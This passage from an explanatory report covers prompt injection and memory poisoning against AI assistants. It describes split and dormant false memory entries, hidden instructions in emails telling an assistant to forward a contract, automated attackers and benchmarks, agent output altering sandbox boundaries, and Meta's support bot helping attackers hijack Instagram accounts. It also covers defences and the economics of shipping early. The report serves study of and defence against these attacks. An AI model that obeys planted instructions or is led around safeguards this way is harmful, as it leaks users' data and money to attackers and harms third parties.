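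Checking memory entries one at a time works less well when each entry looks harmless on its own. An attacker could tell Dana's assistant in three separate emails that a supplier has two bank accounts, that the newer one clears faster, and what its number is. Other entries have no effect until the assistant does a particular task, such as the month-end report. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds on ten models. The table shows how often the assistant did what the attacker wanted, and its accuracy without an attack.

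| Defence | One false entry | Split across entries | Dormant entry | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 94.4% |
| Consistency check before saving | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 93.7% |
| Several defences combined | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 93.8% |
| Standard filter for improbable wording | 50.5% | 45.2% | 68.8% | 61.3% |

The combined defence reduced accuracy only slightly, while the wording filter cut it by a third and stopped few attacks. Average accuracy can also hide losses. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested four defences on harmless conversations and found no detectable loss of accuracy. Yet a screen at retrieval withheld at least one memory for 14.9 percent of questions, and an audit of 50 such decisions found good reason for only 2. The withheld memories mostly didn't affect the answers in this test, but the margins of error were too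 wide to rule out an accuracy loss of a few points.

False facts in plain language are the hardest memory attacks to screen, because a filter can't tell that an account number, for example, is wrong unless it has the right one to compare it with. Dash and colleagues tested four prompt injection detectors, and the best caught 84 percent of memory attacks with obvious signs such as commands, but only 43 percent of those without. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested Aegis, a memory system from Karunanidhi's own company, with 360 ordinary sentences that stated something false. Aegis's screen rejected none of them. They made up only 1.2 percent of the memory but cut the share of questions answered correctly from 85 to 30 percent.

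The system can instead judge an entry by its source. Aegis ranks entries by a weighted sum of their similarity to the question and the trustworthiness of their source. With the original weights, a trusted entry could outrank an untrusted one only if the untrusted one's lead in similarity was less than 0.175. The attacker gained 0.32 in similarity by wording the false entries like the expected questions, so the ranking made no detectable difference. Giving more weight to the source raised accuracy from 32 to 70 percent when most untrusted entries were harmless and the answers came from trusted ones. When the answers came from untrusted sources, accuracy fell to 4 percent because the system no longer retrieved any of the entries that contained them.

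Dana's assistant would have this problem, since much of what it should remember arrives in other people's emails. If it ignored them all, it wouldn't store the false bank details, but it also wouldn't remember that Mr Okafor is unavailable in the mornings. Bhowmik's tests don't measure this loss of useful information, because every message in them counted as the user's own and the source check never rejected anything.

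Source labels can also be wrong. When an agent summarises a web page in its own words, the note may lose its link to the page and look like the agent's own. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) proposes setting the label permanently when the agent first writes the entry, so that later rewriting can't give the entry more authority. Dana's assistant could then use Mr Okafor's preference to suggest an afternoon, but it would need confirmation from a source she trusts before paying into a new account.

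## Can the weaknesses be removed without giving up the features?

Vendors have fixed some of the flaws described so far without taking away anything users need. For example, users lose nothing useful when an assistant blocks images that send their conversations to a stranger's server. A one-line check would also stop the forged click in Claude for Chrome without removing a feature. The underlying weakness is harder to fix because Dana wants her assistant to act on what other people write. When Mr Okafor emails to move Thursday's visit, the assistant is supposed to change the calendar. Programmers could stop databases from running what visitors type without losing any features, because a database should never do that.

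That is the best reason to think the weakness is inseparable from the features. But a good secretary reads all sorts of letters without obeying them, and perhaps a careful vendor can get a model to do the same. Vendors can train the model to resist attacks, screen its inputs and outputs, or build the system so that a successful attack can't do much.

### Training the model to resist

The developer trains the model on simulated jobs with hostile instructions planted in the material, and rewards it for finishing the job and ignoring those instructions. This training requires many attacks, which OpenAI produces with GPT-Red, an attacking model trained by self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, about 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct attacks worked on GPT-5.6 Sol in August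 2026. In OpenAI's indirect tests, where the instructions arrive through a tool, the average attack success rate was 3.77 percent.

Training leaves the features in place, but an overtrained model might ignore Mr Okafor's request along with the hostile ones. An attack success rate doesn't measure this, since a model that ignored every email would have a rate of zero.

Trained resistance also depends heavily on the attacker. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports tests with Shade, an automated attacker that learns from its failures, built by the security company Gray Swan. Shade had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. The first version, trained against earlier Claude models, succeeded on 2.68 percent of attempts against Claude Opus 5. Gray Swan then trained a second version for longer, on more varied attacks, and it succeeded on 90.93 percent. The success rate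 against Claude Sonnet 5, the most resistant model in both tests, rose from 0.3 to 19.47 percent.

Anthropic calls this a stress test, because Shade practised on the same scenarios it was scored on. Real attackers don't know the exact set-up they face, and repeated attempts may get them noticed. That applies to a stranger who emails Dana once, but anyone can subscribe to a popular assistant and practise on their own account, where only the vendor might notice.

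### Screening what goes in and out

A vendor can also put separate checks around the model. Anthropic's "probes" inspect each tool result before the model acts on it and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. A second classifier examines the model's tool calls and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic calls the combination auto mode, and it is now the default in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. In Dana's case, the probes might catch the white paragraph in the competitor's email. If they missed it, the second classifier could still stop the assistant from sending the contract.

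The probes cut the stronger Shade's success rate against Opus 5 from 90.93 to 18.21 percent, but Shade still succeeded at least once in each of the 40 scenarios. The probes reduced its success rate against Sonnet 5 much less, from 19.47 to 15.76 percent.

Auto mode did better in a browser test with 110 scenarios and ten attempts at each. No attack succeeded against Fable 5.1, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, whereas 2.64 percent had worked on Fable 5.1 without safeguards. However, the testers had developed these attacks against the older Opus 4.7, so the result doesn't show how auto mode would do against someone who had practised on it.

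Screens also make mistakes. Anthropic accepts that its classifiers for cyber misuse will block some harmless work. On Fable 5.1, this safeguard against malicious users also made the product easier for outsiders to hijack. When the cyber classifier is triggered, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. In the test with the stronger Shade, this happened to about 64 percent of requests, and every successful attack came through Opus 4.8.

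None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. This may be the best result so far for a trained model against a strong attacker. It could also overstate the model's robustness, because the classifier may have diverted the most effective attacks before they reached it.

### Limiting what a fooled model can do

Training and screening both rely on a model to judge hostile text correctly, and an attacker can keep rewording that text. System-level defences instead use ordinary software to set limits.

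One design splits the assistant into two models, a planner and a reader. The planner receives Dana's request but no emails, and sets the steps: open Mr Okafor's latest message, find the date he wants, check the calendar and reply. The reader, which has no tools, then opens the email and fills in a form whose only field is a date. If the email contains a hidden instruction to forward a contract, the reader can't carry it out or pass it on through the date field.

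The attacker can still get a false date into the form. The design also works only when the planner can foresee the steps. If Dana says "do whatever the client needs", the plan has to depend on the email, which removes the separation. The delayed attack on Google Assistant described earlier exploited a similar gap.

Another design tracks where data came from. Each item carries labels for its source and for who may see it, and anything the model derives from the item inherits them. Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the labels against a rule. Suppose the rule forbids sending confidential material to an address that came from an untrusted source. The contract is confidential and the competitor's address came from his own email, which is untrusted, so the code blocks the message. The code doesn't read the email, so the email's wording can't change the result.

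Microsoft has developed a system of this kind called FIDES. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes it as preventing indirect prompt injection deterministically, or every time. More attempts don't help the attacker unless the labels are wrong or the rule has a gap.

Labels are difficult to use because they spread. Once the assistant has read the morning's mail, anything it writes may derive partly from untrusted text. A strict rule would block the reply to Mr Okafor, but a loose one might let the contract through. A similar problem arose in the memory system Aegis when it gave more weight to trusted sources.

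A simpler option is to narrow the agent's permissions by running it in a sandbox and giving it an allow-list of commands it may use without asking. Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), says these controls can fail when an agent rather than a person gives the commands. Poireault (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* that Fogel described attacks that an allow-list made easier because it already included every command the attacker needed. In other cases, the agent's own output changed the boundaries of its sandbox.

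Meta's "rule of two" would allow an agent only two parts of the lethal trifecta in any session without human approval. Fogel considers this useful for limiting damage but not a complete defence, since researchers have shown attacks that need only two of the parts.

The remaining option is user approval. If Dana had to confirm every outgoing email, she would have a good chance of noticing a contract being sent to a stranger. But if the assistant sends 40 messages a day, she would have to review 10,000 in a working year, of which perhaps one is hostile. Few people would keep reading carefully through that many, and doing so would use up much of the time the assistant was meant to save.

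Approval also fails when the request looks normal. SmarterArticles points out that in the demonstration that stole a WhatsApp history, the user never had to approve the malicious tool, because that tool's description changed how an already approved tool behaved.

### One model, many success rates

The table shows results only for Claude Opus 5 with reasoning on. All figures except the PromptArmor one come from the Fable 5.1 card.

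| Setting | Attacker | Attempts | No injection safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating a desktop | Shade, tuned on the test cases | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | 0.18% | 0.18% |
| Coding, tools and desktop | Fixed attacks from public contests | 1 | 0.4% | – |
| Coding, tools and desktop | Fixed attacks from public contests | Up to 15 | 4.8% | – |
| Browser | Fixed attacks developed on Opus 4.7 | 10 in each of 110 scenarios | 2.09% | 0% |
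| Coding | First Shade | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 2.68% | 0.39% |
| Office work (PromptArmor) | Attacks modelled on real cases | Apparently 210 in all | 10.0% | – |
| Coding | Stronger Shade | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 90.93% | 18.21% |

The row for up to 15 attempts gives the chance of at least one success, and the other rows give the share of attempts that succeeded. A vendor that advertised 0 percent and a critic who cited 91 percent could both be accurate.

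Even the same benchmark changes over time. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gave Opus 5's attack success rate on Gray Swan's benchmark as 2.0 percent after 15 attempts, down from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. The card for Fable 5.1 gives Opus 5's rate as 4.8 percent. Between the two reports, the benchmark gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the testers began counting answers from substitute models.

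On that larger set, Fable 5.1 scored 0.1 percent on one attempt and 1.0 percent after 15. Its failures were mostly in desktop tasks. When it used tools such as a mailbox connector, it scored 0.0 percent after 15 attempts. The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 9.2 percent after 15 attempts, and most others scored between 24 and 53 percent.

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* compares newer models. It plants attacks in long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and checks whether the attacker achieves a goal such as stealing data or installing ransomware. These are some of its results, with 95 percent margins of error in percentage points:

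| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% ± 2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% ± 2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% ± 3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% ± 4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% ± 6.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% ± 7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% ± 4.0 |

Every percentage is consistent with 210 attacks per model, so probably five succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon and 21 against Fable 5.2. The margins of error for GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 overlap, so their order may be due to chance. PromptArmor is a security company with a commercial interest in high attack success rates. Its rate for GPT-5.6 Sol is almost nine times OpenAI's own figure for indirect attacks, which is a reason not to rely on either number alone.

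### Progress across generations

Newer models generally resist hijacking better. In an Anthropic browser test without safeguards, 50.7 percent of attempts succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 31.5 percent against Opus 4.8, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*. With safeguards on, the rate for Opus 4.8 was 0.5 percent. The improvement was even larger on desktop tasks. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that 17.8 percent of single attempts succeeded against Opus 4.6. In the later desktop test, 0.18 percent of attempts succeeded against Opus 5.

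Newer models aren't always more robust, though. Anthropic found Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several kinds of agent work, but the company's safeguards closed the gap. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticises Anthropic for reporting Mythos 5's weaker injection defences under a reassuring headline, and notes comparable regressions at OpenAI. In PromptArmor's test, attackers hijacked Kimi K3 31.4 percent of the time, and the later Kimi K3.1 Pro did worse.

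Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks after Fable 5.1, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test. It also reports that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions and refused malicious user requests less often than any other model compared. A vendor can make a model more resistant to injection by outsiders while making it less resistant to jailbreaks and other misuse.

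### Why 1 percent can still matter

Suppose a defence lets through 1 percent of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. If the vendor cuts the rate to 0.1 percent, the attacker needs about 1,000 attempts for the same chance, which may not be much harder if the attempts are automated.

Real attempts aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for that model, which allow a check:

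| Attempts | If independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The formula overstates the danger from repeated attempts because some targets are much harder to hijack than others. In an extreme case, one assistant in ten is hijacked by 10 percent of attempts and the other nine by none, so the average success rate is still 1 percent. A hundred attempts on each would almost certainly hijack the weak one and none of the others, so an assistant picked at random has about a 10 percent chance of being hijacked, far below the 63 percent the formula gives.

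An attacker who doesn't care which firm they rob can avoid this problem by sending one email to many firms. At a success rate of 1 percent, a message to 1,000 inboxes hijacks ten assistants on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. At 0.1 percent, a vendor serving the 100,000 small firms imagined earlier could expect about 100 victims from a single mailing to all of them, even though each firm could reasonably consider its own risk negligible.

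### Is the problem solvable?

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre doubts that anyone can fix prompt injection the way programmers fixed SQL injection, because language models don't separate instructions from data. Designers should therefore assume that some attacks will succeed and limit the damage.

Fogel gives a similar reason. According to Poireault, he wants monitoring that works as fast as the agents do, automatic ways to stop them, and credentials that expire quickly. The Decoder reports that OpenAI, which has reason to be optimistic, also admitted that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

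The best case against them is that their argument explains why a model can't guarantee resistance, but not how often it will fail. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios, which is why The Decoder suggested that Anthropic might have solved the problem in the browser. If attack success rates keep dropping, the lack of a guarantee could matter as little as it does with human staff, who can't guarantee that they will never fall for a fraud.

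The coding results make that hard to accept yet. VentureBeat reported that in February, all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 in a constrained coding environment failed. By September, a better attacker was succeeding on most attempts against the newer Opus 5. The tests may differ in other ways, but a zero success rate shows only that the attacks used in that test failed.

Data tracking gives the optimists a stronger argument, because the guarantee doesn't have to come from the model. Ordinary code can keep a contract from going to an address that arrived by email, even if the model has been completely fooled. For that one action, the code does what a parameterised query does for a database. But Dana has to handle some legitimate requests herself, such as when a client wants his contract sent to a new accountant. The rule also wouldn't protect her from other harms, such as a false date in the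 calendar.

The differences between vendors also suggest that the current level of risk isn't inherent. All the models in PromptArmor's test read outside text and used tools to do the same office work, yet their rates ranged from 2.4 to 91.4 percent. Some of the weakness may be permanent, but that part can't explain such a wide gap.

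## Why a vendor may ship a feature before securing it

The wide gap between models in PromptArmor's test suggests that vendors could avoid much of the risk. Some may not know how, or may not have tried. Economists who study computer security offer another explanation: a competent, well-informed company can profit from shipping early when other people bear much of the harm. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson blamed insecure systems at least as much on bad incentives as on bad technology.

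### Who pays for fraud

Anderson's best evidence came from cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud and spent less on security.

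The European banks did not even save money. Anderson and Moore, in *Information Security Economics*, suggest that British bank staff grew lazy because they knew nobody would take complaints seriously. The banks in the four countries may have differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that a company can spend heavily on security and still spend badly if it doesn't pay for failures.

People also spend too little on security when the victim would be a stranger. In early 2000, attackers took over large numbers of computers and used them to flood well-known websites with traffic. The economist Hal Varian observed that a computer's owner might pay $100 to protect it, but not even $1 to stop it being used to attack Amazon. Dana may likewise be willing to spend more to protect her firm's bank account than Mr Okafor's contract.

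### The race to be first

Anderson explained early release by three properties of software markets. A product is often worth more to each user when more people use it. The first copy may cost millions to make, while further copies cost almost nothing. Customers find it expensive to switch to another product. These conditions tend to produce one dominant company, so a vendor has to get into the market quickly. Anderson described the resulting attitude as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", and considered it perfectly rational.

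Anderson's textbook chapter *Economics* (2020) shows what a locked-in customer is worth. Suppose a firm has paid $150 each for 100 copies of Microsoft Office. The firm will move to a free alternative if retraining and file conversion would cost less than $15,000, but if they would cost more, Microsoft can raise the price.

A vendor in this kind of race also needs other companies to write software for its product, and security makes their work harder. Most applications for Windows NT ran with administrator privileges, which made its access controls largely irrelevant. Vendors also pushed security work onto users. Web browsers, for example, left people to decide whether to trust a site's security certificate, which led to many phishing attacks. A competing system would instead have made banks pay to issue certificates to their customers.

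AI assistants do something similar when they ask the user to approve an action. The vendor can release a powerful tool sooner, but the user has to spot the attack. In the Cursor demonstration, the approval box didn't show the stolen key.

A vendor that wants repeat customers has reason to listen when they complain about security. Security problems annoyed Microsoft's customers so much that in 2003 Bill Gates halted development until every engineer had taken a course in secure coding. Microsoft then invested in better testing and regular patches, and later versions of Windows had fewer exploitable flaws. But Microsoft already dominated the market by 2003, and Anderson's theory predicts that a vendor will start to add security once it is dominant.

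### Security that buyers can't see

Even a buyer who wants a secure product may not be able to recognise one. Anderson borrowed an example from the economist George Akerlof, in which a town has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000. Only the sellers know which is which. A buyer who expects an even chance of either will offer $2,000, but nobody will sell a good car for that. Only bad cars stay on the market, so the price drops to $1,000.

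If buyers can't tell which assistant is harder to hijack, they won't pay extra for it, so a vendor that spends more on security can't recover the cost. Anderson and Moore think this problem can be worse in security than in the used-car market, because sometimes even the vendor doesn't know how secure its product is.

AI buyers have more information than Akerlof's car buyers did, since vendors publish system cards and outsiders run benchmarks. But the published attack success rates for Claude Opus 5 range from 0 to 91 percent depending on the test, and Dana cannot tell which figure applies to her office.

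A large bank can hire people to work that out, and can refuse to buy until the vendor fixes what they find. Smaller customers who use the same model benefit too. But the bank will press hardest for protection against its own losses, which may not include losses to outsiders. Anderson also points out that managers often knowingly buy inferior products from famous suppliers, because nobody gets fired for that choice.

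Certification doesn't necessarily help. Under the Orange Book, an older American scheme, the government evaluated products it would itself rely on. A later European scheme had the vendor pay for the evaluation, and the international Common Criteria kept that arrangement. Vendors could then look for the evaluator who asked the fewest questions. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputes over such certificates, and didn't find the scheme satisfactory in any of them.

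### Why features accumulate

Features are much easier to sell than security because buyers can see them. A buyer will notice within a day whether an assistant can manage her calendar, but she may never learn whether it would have resisted a hostile email.

In *On the Insecurity of Software Bloat*, Schneier (2024) recommends an essay whose complaint is that the world ships too much code, most of it written by third parties and never inspected, and whose remedy is to expose less of it. The case for exposing less is stronger for AI agents, because their features combine to create new attack paths. A product team that adds a connector may test it but overlook how it combines with other features.

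Even when security isn't involved, a software monopolist may release more upgrades than is best for society, as Ellison and Fudenberg (2000) showed in *The neo-Luddite's lament*. In their model, the old version can't read files from the new one, so each person who upgrades makes the product less useful to those who don't. That problem matters less for an assistant that runs on the vendor's servers, where everyone can get the new version at once. But an upgrade can still harm people who didn't choose it, as when Dana connects her mailbox and exposes Mr Okafor's messages.

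In *Why so many features?*, the software engineer Bertrand Meyer defends the vendors. He suspects that many seemingly pointless features exist because a large customer such as Boeing insisted on them, and warns that "your bloat may be my lifeline". Some customers' need for a risky feature is a good reason to offer it, but a weaker reason to turn it on for everybody, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT's memory.

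### Selling first and fixing later

A vendor that ships early can often repair the product afterward. Suppose a patch costs $200,000 to write and almost nothing to distribute. That is $200 per customer with 1,000 customers, but 20 cents with a million. *Sell First Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models this difference and predicts that a vendor with a larger market will release a buggier product earlier and patch it later. A maker of physical goods doesn't get the same advantage from size because it has to repair each item separately.

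The model also implies that a software monopolist releases its product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society, which weighs against slowing vendors down. Users go without the product's benefits while they wait. With two competing firms, the one that offers customers more value releases its product earlier than a monopolist would. The product has more bugs at first, but the firm also invests more in patches.

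An early release with known bugs may be good for customers overall. The case for releasing early is weaker when the bugs hurt people who aren't customers, since they don't benefit from getting the product sooner. A patch also can't recover data that has already been stolen, and OpenAI took almost twelve weeks to fix the flaws behind ZombieAgent.

*Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) presents evidence that competition affects how long vendors take to patch a flaw, including when the other companies affected by it work in different markets. Anderson and Moore cite research in which public disclosure of flaws made vendors fix them faster. Attacks rose at first, but reported vulnerabilities later fell.

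### What has changed since 2001

Anderson wrote about software that customers installed on their own computers. Frontier models mostly run on the vendor's servers, so several parts of his analysis fit them less well.

His vendors could serve an extra customer for almost nothing, but every answer from a hosted model uses computing power that costs money, so rapid growth can be expensive. Customers also benefit less from each other, since Dana's assistant doesn't get much better at reading email when another firm buys one. Shared standards such as MCP let developers write a tool once for several assistants, so a vendor has less need to win developers over before its rivals do.

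Lock-in has weakened in some ways and strengthened in others. Developers can often switch models fairly easily, and Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect AI agents to make moving data between products even easier. But *Economics* also describes a newer form of lock-in, in which the cloud provider looks after all the customer's data. An assistant's memory probably adds to lock-in, because a user who switches may have to teach the new assistant from scratch.

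The biggest difference is in patching. Microsoft had to persuade millions of people to install a fix, while the vendor of a hosted model can change it for everyone in an afternoon. The vendor can't do the same for software on the user's own device, such as the macOS app that exposed ChatGPT users to a leak OpenAI had already closed on the web. Fast patching also helps only if a fix exists, so a vendor can't count on being able to "get it right by version 3" with prompt injection, which nobody has yet solved.

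*Patching the Cloud*, a theoretical study from 2015, found that a vendor hosting its own software does best by releasing it earlier and with more defects than a vendor of installed software would, and by patching a smaller share of those defects. This was true even though the hosting vendor bears more of the cost when the software fails. The hosted product could still end up with fewer defects after patching than would be socially efficient, because removing defects also costs money.

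### A small model of testing time

A simple model, with made-up numbers, can show how these incentives interact. A vendor has finished a feature and must decide how many weeks, *t*, to test it before release. Each week of delay costs the vendor *d*. If it released the feature untested, the expected harm would be *H*. Testing reduces this to H·e^(−kt), where *k* measures how quickly testing finds and removes problems. The vendor bears a share *s* of the harm, and other people bear the rest. The total cost to the vendor is:

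d·t + s·H·e^(−kt)

It should keep testing as long as another week would save it more than the delay costs. At the best stopping point the two are equal, so s·k·H·e^(−kt) = d. Solving for *t* gives:

t = (1/k) · ln(s·k·H / d)

If the answer is negative, the vendor does best by not testing. Suppose H is $100 million, d is $5 million a week, and k is 0.5, so each week of testing removes about 39 percent of the remaining harm.

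| Vendor's share of harm | Weeks of testing | Cost of delay | Expected harm left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.6 | $23 million | $10 million | $33 million |
| 50% | 3.2 | $16 million | $20 million | $36 million |
| 20% | 1.4 | $7 million | $50 million | $57 million |
| 10% | 0 | $0 | $100 million | $100 million |

The vendor that bears 10 percent of the harm does no testing, although testing would be cheap compared with the harm. Testing initially prevents harm at a rate of $50 million a week, but the vendor would bear only $5 million of that, and a week's delay costs it the same amount.

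Reputation and repeat sales raise *s*. If a vendor pays compensation for 10 percent of the harm, and every dollar of harm also costs it 10 cents in lost business, its share becomes 20 percent and it tests for 1.4 weeks. But the vendor loses business only if customers find out what happened, and Mr Okafor might know only that a competitor had underbid him. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

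Delay also hurts users, which the table leaves out. Suppose users lose $5 million for each week they wait. The full cost of delay is then $10 million a week, and the best testing time for everyone together falls from 4.6 weeks to 3.2. A vendor that paid for all the harm but ignored its users' losses from waiting would test for too long, so full liability can sometimes make a vendor too slow, much like the monopolist in *Sell First Fix Later*. With these numbers, paying for a 50 percent share of the harm happens to give exactly the right testing time.

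Cheap remote patching can lead a vendor to release a feature sooner without making anyone safer. Suppose quick fixes after release would halve *H* to $50 million. The vendor with full liability now tests for 3.2 weeks instead of 4.6, and the expected harm is still $10 million. The vendor with a 20 percent share stops testing altogether, and the expected harm is still $50 million. Whenever the vendor tests at all, the remaining harm equals d/(s·k), which doesn't depend on *H*.

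In the model, even a vendor with full liability wouldn't test if *k* were below 0.05, meaning that a week of testing removed less than about 5 percent of the harm. It would have to decide whether to sell the feature at all. Real testing is less predictable than the model's smooth curve, because different testers find different flaws and an attacker may need only one. The value of *d* isn't fixed either, since a competitor's planned launch would make each week of delay more expensive.

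### When the vendor's customers are businesses

Many vendors sell models to companies that build their own products on them. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses one provider that sells to several competing firms, using travel agencies with AI chatbots as the example. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers and the provider bears none of the damage.

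The provider first decides how much to invest in safety. Each agency then bargains with the provider over the fee, decides how much safety work to add, and competes for customers. A safer model saves the agencies money, so the provider can charge them more and has some reason to invest. But it gets only part of that gain through bargaining, so it may invest less than would maximise the industry's total profit. The agencies would be better off if they jointly paid the provider to do more, but each one negotiates alone.

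In these formulas, the size of the shortfall depends on the provider's bargaining power, φ, and on ρ, a measure of how well its safety data carries over to the agencies' work, both between 0 and 1. If the agencies pay a flat subscription and still do some safety work themselves, the provider invests about φ^(1/(1−ρ)) of the amount that would maximise industry profit. If both values are 0.5, it invests about a quarter of that amount.

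The agencies, by contrast, invest more in safety than would maximise their combined profits. A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and helps it take customers from the others, and the agency ignores their losses. If five agencies offer fairly similar services (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and accident costs halve whenever safety data doubles, the formulas put the level of safety about 53 percent above the one that maximises industry profit.

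With the same numbers, however, the agencies invest slightly less in safety than would maximise the sum of profits and consumers' gains. That sum excludes the direct harm that accidents do to consumers, which Tsoy adds only in an extension. Tsoy omits third parties such as Mr Okafor entirely.

Tsoy also finds that shifting existing liability from the agencies to the provider wouldn't make anyone safer, because the provider would raise its fees to cover it. In the testing model, the outcome depends entirely on the vendor's share of the harm. The results differ because of who bears the rest of the harm. Tsoy's agencies can pay less for an unsafe model, so their losses reduce the provider's fees. Mr Okafor can't do that, because he doesn't buy anything from the vendor.

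More competition between vendors wouldn't necessarily help either. Tsoy suggests that with several providers and some switching costs, fees would fall but investment in safety would stay the same. This assumes that accidents don't damage the provider's reputation, which is doubtful for companies like OpenAI and Anthropic that also sell to the public under their own names. The analysis also excludes catastrophic risks and covers errors that decline steadily as developers add training data. Errors found by an attacker who searches for whatever the training missed may not decline in the same way.

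### Deploying what nobody has checked

Customers may not make up for a vendor's carelessness by checking the assistant's work, because checking may cost them more than it saves. Catalini and colleagues argue that AI is making work cheap, while checking it stays expensive because it takes skilled people's time. A firm will automate a task if the machine costs less than a worker. It will check the result only if checking costs less than the firm is prepared to spend, which depends on its own losses from a mistake. When automation is cheap and checking is expensive, the firm does best to use the output unchecked and let others bear part of the risk.

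The small firms imagined earlier were in this position. Checking every outgoing message would have cost each firm 15 times the average loss it prevented, and the client bore that loss.

Catalini and colleagues measure the resulting externality as:

X = (1 − τ) · (1 − v) · L

Here *L* is the amount of work that agents do, *v* is the share that people can check, and τ, between 0 and 1, is how closely the agents follow human intentions. Suppose a company's agents do 1,000 hours of work a week, its staff can check 600 of them, and τ is 0.9. The externality is 0.1 × 0.4 × 1,000, or 40 hours of unchecked work that nobody would have wanted. If the agents' work grows to 10,000 hours and the staff stays the same, they can check only 6 percent of it, and the externality rises to 940 hours, more than twenty times as much for ten times the work.

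Catalini and colleagues worry mainly about agents that gradually drift from what people want. An attacker makes this worse by choosing the moment and the target. The damage may also stay hidden for a long time, as when code passes every test but contains a security hole. Until someone finds the hole, the company looks more productive.

The argument holds only if checking stays expensive. Companies will be tempted to have AI check AI, but Catalini and colleagues warn that a checker built like the agent is likely to miss the same mistakes. They assume this effect is large but don't measure it. Anthropic's probes give mixed evidence on AI checks, since they helped Opus 5 much more than Sonnet 5. Some checks, such as the data-tracking rules described earlier, need neither a person nor a second model.

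A vendor's product design can therefore make checking much cheaper. But Dana has little reason to pay extra for such a design if her clients bear the losses. Catalini and colleagues propose making companies that deploy agents pay for the harm they can be expected to cause, which would give those companies a reason to pay for checking.

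## Who has paid for attacks so far

How long a vendor should test depends on how much of the harm from attacks it bears, and there is little evidence on that. Most of the attacks described so far were demonstrations, which took researchers some time and left the vendor with a flaw to fix. Attacks with real victims are rarer, and the harm from them is distributed differently.

### What vendors pay for

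Vendors do put work into fixing flaws. Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak, and vendors promptly fixed almost all of the 14 data leaks on Willison's list.

Vendors don't accept every report. Many companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders only for reports of flaws within the programme's scope. A vendor that excludes prompt injection avoids paying rewards for it, but researchers then have less reason to look for such attacks. In the Security Boulevard essay, vendors rejected almost every report that wasn't about the model itself.

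This is hard to reconcile with Willison's list. One likely reason is that his cases are public, and a vendor has more incentive to fix a flaw that a researcher is about to publish. The essay names no vendors or flaws, so nobody can compare its account with the vendors' own. Its author also works for a company that looks for such flaws.

A vendor's first response also doesn't settle whether a flaw needs fixing or has been fixed. OpenAI classified a report about ChatGPT's memory as a safety issue and closed it, but later fixed the leak that made the flaw most dangerous. Anthropic acted on the ClaudeBleed report, but another extension could still forge a click after the fix.

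### The Instagram accounts

In March 2026 Meta announced an AI support assistant to help Facebook and Instagram users with account problems. Attackers found that it would also help them take over other people's accounts. *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that they used a VPN, which hides a user's location, to appear to be in the owner's region, and asked the assistant to use a new email address. The system then sent the attacker the means to reset the password.

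Whittaker (2026) reports in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* that Meta told Maine's attorney general it had notified at least 20,225 people about the hacks. Attackers who took over an account could read its private messages and see the owner's contact details and date of birth. Some stolen account names went on sale on dark web markets, according to Tech Times' *Meta AI Support Breach* (2026).

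Reports of the attack differ on some details. Maine's listing gives a start date of about 17 April, while Tangermann cites hackers' messages suggesting that the flaw had existed for several months. Tangermann also says the attackers got past two-factor authentication, a second check at login, but Whittaker says the attack worked only on accounts without it. Tangermann may have meant the verification code that the assistant sent to the attacker's address.

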